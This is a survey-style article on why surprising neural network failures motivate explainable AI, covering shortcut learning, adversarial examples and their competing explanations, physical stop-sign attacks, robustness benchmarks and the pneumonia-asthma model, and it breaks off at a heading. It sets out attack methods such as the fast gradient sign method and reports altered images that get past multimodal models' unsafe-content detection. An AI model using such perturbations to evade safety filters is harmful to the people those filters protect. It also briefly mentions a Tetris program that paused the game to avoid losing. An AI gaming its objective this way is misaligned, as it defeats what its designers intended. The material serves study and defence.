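# Surprising failures of neural networks as a reason for explainable AI, with their consequences for fairness and safety

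## Why surprising failures led researchers to look inside neural networks

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people what in the input, the model or its training led an AI system to produce an output. The field deals mostly with neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, medical image analysis and chatbots, because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. For years high accuracy made this easy to overlook. Then researchers began to find networks that passed their tests but failed in ways no person would. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small to see in an image could flip a network's answer, and wrote of "uninterpretable solutions that could have counter-intuitive properties". In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.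 Failures like these are now a main argument for XAI.

### How a network gets its rules

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Given an image as pixel values, the network outputs a score for each possible label. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. The training program feeds in an example whose correct label is known, measures the error, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over the whole collection of examples, usually many times.

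Let f(z; θ) be the network's output on input z with weights θ, y the right answer, and L a penalty that grows with the error. Training searches for the θ that makes the average of L(f(z; θ), y) as small as possible. This formula does not specify how the network should arrive at its answers. As *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out, it places few constraints on what kind of function will result or how easily anyone could inspect it. Programmers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the penalty, and the optimisation sets the weights.

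A neural network learns features, which are properties of the input that it detects and uses, whether or not people can name them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the usual description for images: early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. However, nothing in the training procedure favours properties that people have words for, and some of the patterns that networks use are almost invisible to the human eye.

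### What a test score leaves out

Developers normally split their data at random, train the network on one part and measure its accuracy on the other, the held-out test set. This shows whether the network has only memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on accidental patterns in the data, because a random split puts the same patterns into both parts.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a toy example of shortcut learning. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to classify these pictures perfectly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The network did very well on held-out pictures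 with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the objects around, its accuracy fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify them by position.

Position was a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the network was meant to learn. A convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere in the image, so it could not have used this shortcut. The shortcuts a network can learn therefore depend on its design as well as its data. Real photographs contain many other shortcuts. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, and networks that recognise cows in pastures miss them on beaches. Collecting more pictures does not reliably help, because most of them also show cows on grass.

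Some shortcuts come from a confounder, a factor that creates a misleading association between the input and the label because it is linked to both. Geirhos and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

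A single average also hides what happens to small groups. Suppose 5% of the people in a test set belong to a minority group, and a model is wrong about half of them but only about 2% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 95.6%. A difference between groups in a model's error rate or treatment is called a group gap, and finding it requires measuring each group separately. AUC, a common score in medicine and criminal justice, can hide group gaps too. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that neither accuracy nor AUC offers much assurance that software for predicting reoffending does not discriminate by race.

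Deleting sensitive information does not reliably prevent bias. A hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions came to favor men. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

Finally, the held-out score measures performance on data like the training data, but conditions change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when customers' tastes change or new products appear. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift, because people act on its predictions and so change the situation it is predicting.

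### Brittle and counter-intuitive behaviour

Brittleness and counter-intuitive behaviour are easily confused. Brittleness is a large change in a model's output after a change in the input or setting that should matter little or not at all. For example, shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change the label a network gives it. Counter-intuitive behaviour is behaviour that people would not predict from a model's test scores or from how a person does the task, and it can be stable. One program trained to play Tetris paused the game so that it could never lose, a stable solution that satisfied the scoring rule but defeated the purpose of the game.

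A tester can detect brittleness by altering an input slightly and comparing the two outputs, even without knowing the right answer. This check cannot detect a rule that is wrong but stable, so somebody has to notice what the rule is.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether both problems had faded as models improved. It covered 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, at a time when such models were helping to prove major theorems. The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as the names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

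The usual score is the share of single answers that are right, and the five best models scored 96% to 98% on it. The stricter score is the probability that four answers to each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in all, are all right. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Six correct answers give 1, five give a third, and four give a fifteenth. The family's score is the product over its four questions, so one wrong answer among the 24 lowers it from 1 to a third. The same five models averaged 86% on the stricter score, from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra down to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind on families.

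Much of that drop occurs because sixteen attempts give a model sixteen chances to fail. But when one of the twelve best models gave any wrong or missing answer in a family, 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, it had trouble with exactly one of the four questions and got the other three right all six times. These models are brittle in the sense that they have the ability but lose it when the question changes slightly. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined.

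The exam also revealed counter-intuitive behaviour. The models almost always solved the logical deduction tasks, where people did worst, but were among their worst at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest tasks. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 42.4 points on the family of mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on the vision family.

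These figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models they then tested came out after they had finished writing the questions. The results also do not prove that people are more reliable. Individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody tested them on repeats and variants.

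### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanations can help people judge models where tests fall short. Besides accuracy, people want qualities such as safety and freedom from discrimination, some of which are hard to specify completely. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a partly self-driving car must behave well, and lenders cannot list every confounder that might make a credit score discriminatory. Without a complete list, nobody can train a model to satisfy it or test whether the model does. But if people can see what the model relies on, they can judge whether its reasoning is sound, using standards they could not turn into a test.

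Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. A radar operator may be unsure where a missile is, but can calculate how unsure. Incompleteness cannot be quantified this way, because something has been left out of the problem statement itself. For example, a hospital might tune a system to lower patients' cholesterol and forget to consider whether they will stick to the treatment.

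*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* excludes some cases from its argument for explanation. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, either because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. The paper puts aircraft collision avoidance in the same class because of its record. And where researchers have defined fairness or privacy mathematically, they have made progress without interpretability.

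Geirhos and colleagues recommend routinely testing neural networks on data that differ systematically from the training data. In the star-and-moon case, such a test immediately showed that the network relied on the objects' position. But someone had to suspect position before deciding to move the objects, and a chest X-ray may contain hundreds of possible cues. It is therefore sensible to use explanations to identify suspected causes and intervention tests to check them. An intervention test changes one suspected cause, in the input or inside the model, and measures whether the output changes.

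This whole argument depends on explanations being faithful, meaning that they describe what the model actually computes and not merely what looks plausible. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is arguably worse than none, because it leads people to stop investigating too soon.

### Lipton's objection

A year earlier, Lipton had similarly argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective, accuracy on a test set, does not reflect the real consequences of using it. But the word covers several aims. Some researchers want grounds for trust, while others want clues about cause and effect, assurance that a model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. A method can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. Even "trust" can mean different things. A police department may trust a model to forecast crime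 accurately but have no reason to trust it to account for racial bias in the arrest records.

Calling a model transparent can likewise mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that every part has an intelligible meaning, or that the training method provably arrives at a unique solution. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, fails the first standard if it has thousands of inputs, despite the reputation of linear models for transparency. The weights can also mislead. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weakened immunity. Lipton adds that humans meet none of the three standards.

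None of this refutes Doshi-Velez and Kim, who themselves complain that the field relies on "you'll know it when you see it". But it does mean that anyone who says a method makes a model interpretable has to say for what purpose, and show evidence that it serves that purpose. After ten years, researchers still have not settled on a definition. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats "explanation" as an umbrella term for several notions of correctness, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* still counts the formal conditions for an interpretable model as an open question.

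### Three ways of looking

An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read its parts directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, recommends such models for high-stakes decisions. Its examples include decision trees, scoring systems that add up a few points, and additive models, in which each input contributes separately to the result. These models serve as their own explanations, so there is little risk that the explanation misrepresents the model. The difficulty is getting them to perform well. Lipton notes that linear models often match neural networks only after experts have heavily reworked the inputs, and by then the inputs may be hard to understand.

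When people cannot read a model, researchers turn to post hoc explanations, which they compute after training. The most familiar kind is the attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A common method calculates, for every pixel, how much the score for the chosen label would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the image accordingly. The map applies only to that image, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. It also shows which parts of the image mattered but not what the network used in them, so a bright patch over a cat could reflect the animal's outline or the texture of its fur.

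Other researchers study the features inside the network. In work from 2015 that Lipton describes, Mordvintsev and colleagues picked units in the hidden layers and altered an image step by step to make those units respond more strongly. For some units, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals. This kind of work can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. But it is slow, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

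### Who wants an explanation

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) sorts the interested parties into users, developers, affected parties, deployers (the organisations that put a system into use) and regulators. Their needs differ. A developer wants to find the fault quickly, while a doctor or loan officer using the system wants to know whether to rely on a particular answer. Regulators and auditors want formal documentation, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

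Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that most explanations went to engineers debugging models they had built. Few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. Interviewees said this was because explanations often disagreed with what subject experts believed, some took too long to compute, and some risked leaking private data. Financial firms also wanted to use explanations in internal audits to check for brittleness, by changing inputs slightly and looking for unexpectedly large changes in the output.

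The law has since become more favourable to people affected by automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that the person affected is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that is clear enough for them to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to reporting an intervention test on their own file. The ruling rests on EU data protection law. Under the separate AI Act, obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education were due to apply from August 2026,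 but the law firm Cooley reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027.

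## Image changes too small to see that flip the answer

The clearest cases of brittleness come from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by too little to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also reported a less famous finding, which suggests that single units inside a network may have no meaning of their own. If so, people cannot understand a network by looking at its units one at a time. And if a network responds to changes that nobody can see, an explanation based on visible features may miss those changes.

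### Single units and random directions

At the time, researchers interpreted a hidden unit by finding the images that made it respond most strongly and looking for what those images had in common. If φ(z) is the list of numbers that a layer outputs for image z, then the response of unit i is φ(z)·e_i. Here e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Szegedy and colleagues used this method on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one unit, the digits with the strongest responses all had a round stroke at the bottom.

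They then replaced e_i with a random direction v, which mixes all the units in random proportions. The top-scoring digits again shared a feature, such as a loop at the lower left. The same happened with AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. The researchers concluded that the meaningful information lies in the whole space of a layer's outputs rather than in individual units.

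The evidence undermines the method of interpreting a unit from its top images, because someone who sees the same stroke in all of them would probably have seen some shared stroke in the top images of a random mixture of units too. It does not prove that units are meaningless, since it consists of rows of images judged by eye.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

To find adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues took an image z that the network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

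minimise ‖r‖₂, provided that the network gives z + r the label l and every pixel of z + r stays between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimised c‖r‖ + L, where L is the penalty for not answering l and the constant c sets how much the size of the change counts. They searched for a value of c at which the label flipped. The procedure is like training, except that it adjusts the image and holds the weights fixed.

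"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that changes too small to see flipped the answer for every image tested, in every network. In one set of photographs, such changes made AlexNet label every image "ostrich", although the photographs looked the same to a person as before. The typical change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable to people, but 51% of the network's answers were still right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Testing a network with random noise can therefore make it look much more stable than it is.

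To test whether weak spots are particular to each network, the researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. But when the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7% errors. The networks therefore shared some weaknesses even though they had no training images in common. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker prepare an image on one network and use it against another whose weights are secret.

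Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The eight limits they list multiply to about 790,000. This product is too large to guarantee that no tiny change can flip the answer, but it doesn't prove that one can.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in extremely rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

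A linear model's score is the weighted sum of its inputs, w·z. Changing the input by η changes the score by w·η. If no single input may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε, or η = ε·sign(w). Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn, which grows with n even though the limit on each change stays the same.

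A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and every input changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a logistic model, which converts the score into a probability, this multiplies the odds by about 36,000. Random noise of the same size has little effect because most of the changes cancel out, so the score typically moves by only 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

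A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it may be close enough. Its counterpart to the weights is the gradient, which states how much the penalty L would rise if each input rose slightly. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇_z L(f(z; θ), y)).

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so the method needs far less computation than the earlier search. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. On MNIST, they used a much larger ε of 0.25, which still left the digits easy for people to read. One network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

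They also attacked a logistic model that told 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Anyone can display this model's weights as a picture, and the most damaging change to an image depends only on the sign of each weight. Yet people don't recognise that change as related to 3s and 7s. So even a model simple enough to read directly may respond to a pattern that means nothing to people.

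If the linear account is right, the direction of a change should matter more than the exact point it reaches. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this by gradually increasing ε and finding that the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches rather than tiny pockets. Adversarial images should also transfer from one model to another, since models trained on the same task should learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Combining twelve networks barely helped, leaving an error rate of 91.1%. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake. It also does not explain why training gives weight to patterns that people cannot see.

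### Training on altered images

If the problem is that nothing in training rewards stability, one remedy is to add a reward for it. In adversarial training, the training program alters each image so as to fool the network in its current state, and then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two penalties, one for the original image and one for the altered image:

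½ L(f(z; θ), y) + ½ L(f(z + η; θ), y).

The altered images keep changing as the network learns, because η depends on the current weights. Adversarial training cut the error rate on images made with the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, as the linear account would predict. Adversarial training also made the network slightly more accurate on ordinary digits and its weights easier to interpret. But on the altered digits it still got wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%.

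Later versions of the attack take several small gradient steps instead of one and find more damaging changes. Adversarial training remains the main defence, but it lowers accuracy on harder image datasets.

### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explained in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network responds to invisible patterns because those patterns help to predict the label.

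They treated a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Writing E for the average over the data, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · g(z)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is a robust feature if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

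E[min over δ of y · g(z + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature normally points to the right label, but a small change to the image can make it point to the wrong one. A dog's ears are probably a robust feature, because changing each pixel slightly can't remove them. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of dogs might not be robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor the ears over the texture for being robust.

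Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real data by building a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they picked a new label at random, altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and saved the result under the new label. A picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

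In a stricter version, the new label followed a fixed rule. For example, all dogs were relabelled as cats. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the new network got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial changes are meaningless noise. The new networks learned something from the changes that helped them tell real dogs from real ships. The account also predicts transfer, because networks that learn from similar data will find similar non-robust features.

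Some methods make explanations easier to understand by favouring smooth, natural-looking patterns. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that these methods hide part of what a network does if it partly relies on patterns that are neither smooth nor natural-looking. An explanation of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network does, and the only solution is to change how the network is trained. Fixing the other known failures of attribution maps would not solve this problem.

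The experiments only partly support this conclusion. They show that non-robust features are enough to classify images, and that networks will learn them even when the visible shapes indicate a different class. But they do not measure how much a typical network relies on these features when it classifies an ordinary photograph. If it relies on them only a little, a human-friendly explanation could still be mostly right.

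### Shortcuts and plain bugs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are as useful as they seem. Ilyas and colleagues had tested them only on networks that learn from labels. Li and colleagues also tested three methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. For each method, they trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on the original images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under all four methods, while those trained on non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same layout.

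Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This fits the evidence better than the view that any good model of images would use them. But explanation is still difficult, because a classifier trained on labels may still rely on these shortcuts, and people cannot see them.

Other adversarial examples may involve no feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which other networks learned nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights, and devised a way to count them. They trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random start, and showed them the image before and after the attack. If the copies' answers hardly change, the example counts as a bug. If their answers change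 about as much as they would between two real images with different labels, the attack has probably altered a feature that all the networks learned.

The mix depended on the strength of the attack. When each pixel could change by at most 1 step out of 255, the copies' answers moved by less than a tenth of the normal difference in 64.3% of the successful attacks. At 8 steps, this was true of only 0.2%. Bugs were also fragile. The researchers slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured adversarial images they had designed not to affect the copies, and about 86% went back to their original label. Ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label about 95% of the time.

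A training method that favours weights that still perform well after small changes removed many of the bugs but did not make the underlying features harder to manipulate. Adversarial training helped with both. This is good evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. The boundary between them is less certain, because a real pattern that only one of the five networks learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues accept that there is probably no sharp line between the two. Their account predicts which attacks will transfer, but does not explain how a network stores the features that the stronger attacks manipulate.

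### More features than dimensions

In a third line of work, researchers look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units outputs 20 numbers, so it can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents one feature per direction, it can keep 20 features completely separate. But most features are absent from most images. This lets a network represent more features than the layer has dimensions by allowing their directions to overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

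Suppose that feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, a list of numbers of length 1, and that the layer's output h is the sum of all the a_i v_i. Reading off feature j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all the other features i.

The sum at the end is interference. On ordinary images, few features are active, so the interference stays small. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the target appears to rise by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, even though nothing in the image relates to it. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow's linear model, but here the small changes add up inside the network.

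Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. When they instead used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, superposition fell.

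In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test how adversarial training affects superposition but not the reverse, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They also could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that these had less superposition. In the last group of layers, a strong attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128, so an attack does not seem to need to activate many extra features in those layers.

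Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the theory to predict individual attacks. They trained toy networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence. They then used the overlaps between features to calculate which change to the input should do the most damage, and ran a standard attack program to search for one. The predicted changes and the ones the program found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the networks had one dimension per class, so superposition was unnecessary, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

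The theory also explained why attacks made for one network can transfer to another. When the input features occurred independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the features occurred together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged them almost identically, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

Stevinson and colleagues found some evidence of the same mechanism in image classifiers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the classes. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 with two dimensions for ten classes, but 0.16 with ten dimensions, so the theory explains much less when the network has more dimensions. They therefore argue that superposition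 is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

### What the disagreement means for explanation

Most of these accounts are compatible, since a network may learn real but fragile patterns, store them in overlapping directions, add up small changes almost linearly and have a few bugs as well. Gorton and Lewis's account also fits the training set that looks mislabelled. In their view, the altered images contain mixtures of features that the network really uses, so a new network can learn from them.

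Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data, because some predictive patterns are easy to change. Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute it to how the network encodes features, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an ordinary network relies on features people cannot perceive, and no explanation method can make those features understandable without distorting them. If superposition is the main cause, the network may be using understandable features that have become tangled together, and a method that separates them could produce explanations that are both readable and faithful. Adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to interpret, which fits both views. To decide between them, someone would have to reduce superposition in a full-sized network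 without changing anything else, and then attack it. Until that is possible, it isn't safe to assume that a clear explanation of an ordinary image classifier is complete.

### Altered road signs

The early experiments changed image files, which an attacker in the street cannot normally do. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack on a physical object instead. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, positioned so that the effect would survive changes in distance and angle. The target classifier gave the sign the researchers' chosen wrong label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. The stickers were plainly visible, but a human driver would still have recognised a stop sign.

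The experiment became a standard illustration of how adversarial examples could kill someone, but it tested a classifier, not a car. A classifier names the sign in a picture it is given, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, frame after frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the danger, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cited it as showing that the best detectors of the time withstood these signs. The word "currently" was sensible, though, because *Adversarial camera stickers* itself proposed leaving the signs alone and putting a sticker with small dots on the camera.

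### How robust the best models are in 2026

After more than a decade of work, the best-defended classifiers are much harder to fool but still far from reliable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024 with ordinary models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of the original images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its accuracy fell to 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

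ImageNet is harder. The 30 defended models tested on it averaged 73.1% accuracy on the original images and 46.7% under attack, even though the attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 steps. Bunzel found that ordinary models with the same layouts were on average 8.5 percentage points more accurate on the original images. Defending a model therefore tends to cause more mistakes on ordinary images but fewer under attack. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is.

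*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that resist invisible changes also classify images more the way people do. It used four of the strongest defended ImageNet classifiers. The best of them, Swin-L, scores 79.7% on ordinary images and 62.3% under attack. The researchers used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one answered "lion" and the other "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

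The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Their average had to be about 50%, because on every picture exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matched the person's choice. But none of the four stood out, whereas one that drew its boundaries where people do would have scored close to the 85% to 87% that Reznik and colleagues achieved by predicting each person's choice from the majority of the others. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other defended models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so robustness to small changes brings a model only part of the way towards human judgement.

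Multimodal models, which take both images and text, are also vulnerable, even to attackers who cannot see their weights. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes a photograph of a pizza altered so that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 all described elephants. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), altering images reduced the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. These results date from the autumn of 2026 and concern widely used systems, though developers have since released newer models. The harm is realistic, since people who want to get banned pictures past a filter have a reason to alter them.

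### Unequal robustness

All these scores are averages, which can hide differences between groups in robustness as well as in accuracy. Suppose the linear model in which a tiny change moved the score by 10.5 is equally accurate for two groups of people. For a typical member of the first group, the score is 15 above the threshold for the right answer, but for a typical member of the second it is only 5 above. The same tiny change would then flip the answer for the typical member of the second group but not of the first. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this difference, even if it measured each group separately.

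Superposition gives a reason to expect such differences. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, had overlapping directions in their image classifiers, and that networks trained from different random starts developed much the same overlaps. In a toy network, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then didn't change that class's inputs. A class's vulnerability therefore depends on how the network has arranged its direction relative to the others.

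These experiments used objects and artificial data, not people. A face recognition or medical model could plausibly represent a group with few training examples less distinctly, making its members easier to misclassify, but the experiments do not establish this. An auditor could check by attacking the model separately on images from each group and comparing the error rates.

Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Bunzel's comparison gives only one overall drop in accuracy per model, so it cannot show whether a minority accounts for most of that drop.

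## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

A stable, accurate model can still be dangerous to use. In the mid-1990s, a large research project on the cost of health care tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input one fixed weight. The project's researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

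### How the fault came to light

The team had also trained a rule-based system, which was less accurate but produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was real. Asthmatic patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster.

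The researchers found this rule in the rule-based system, and nobody inspected the neural network. They reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the more accurate network must have learned it too. They could have checked with an intervention test, switching the asthma entry from "yes" to "no" for the same patients and comparing the network's outputs, but Caruana and colleagues describe no such test.

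The team knew several ways to fix the asthma rule, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because it might have other faults that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight and change it.

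### An additive model that people can read

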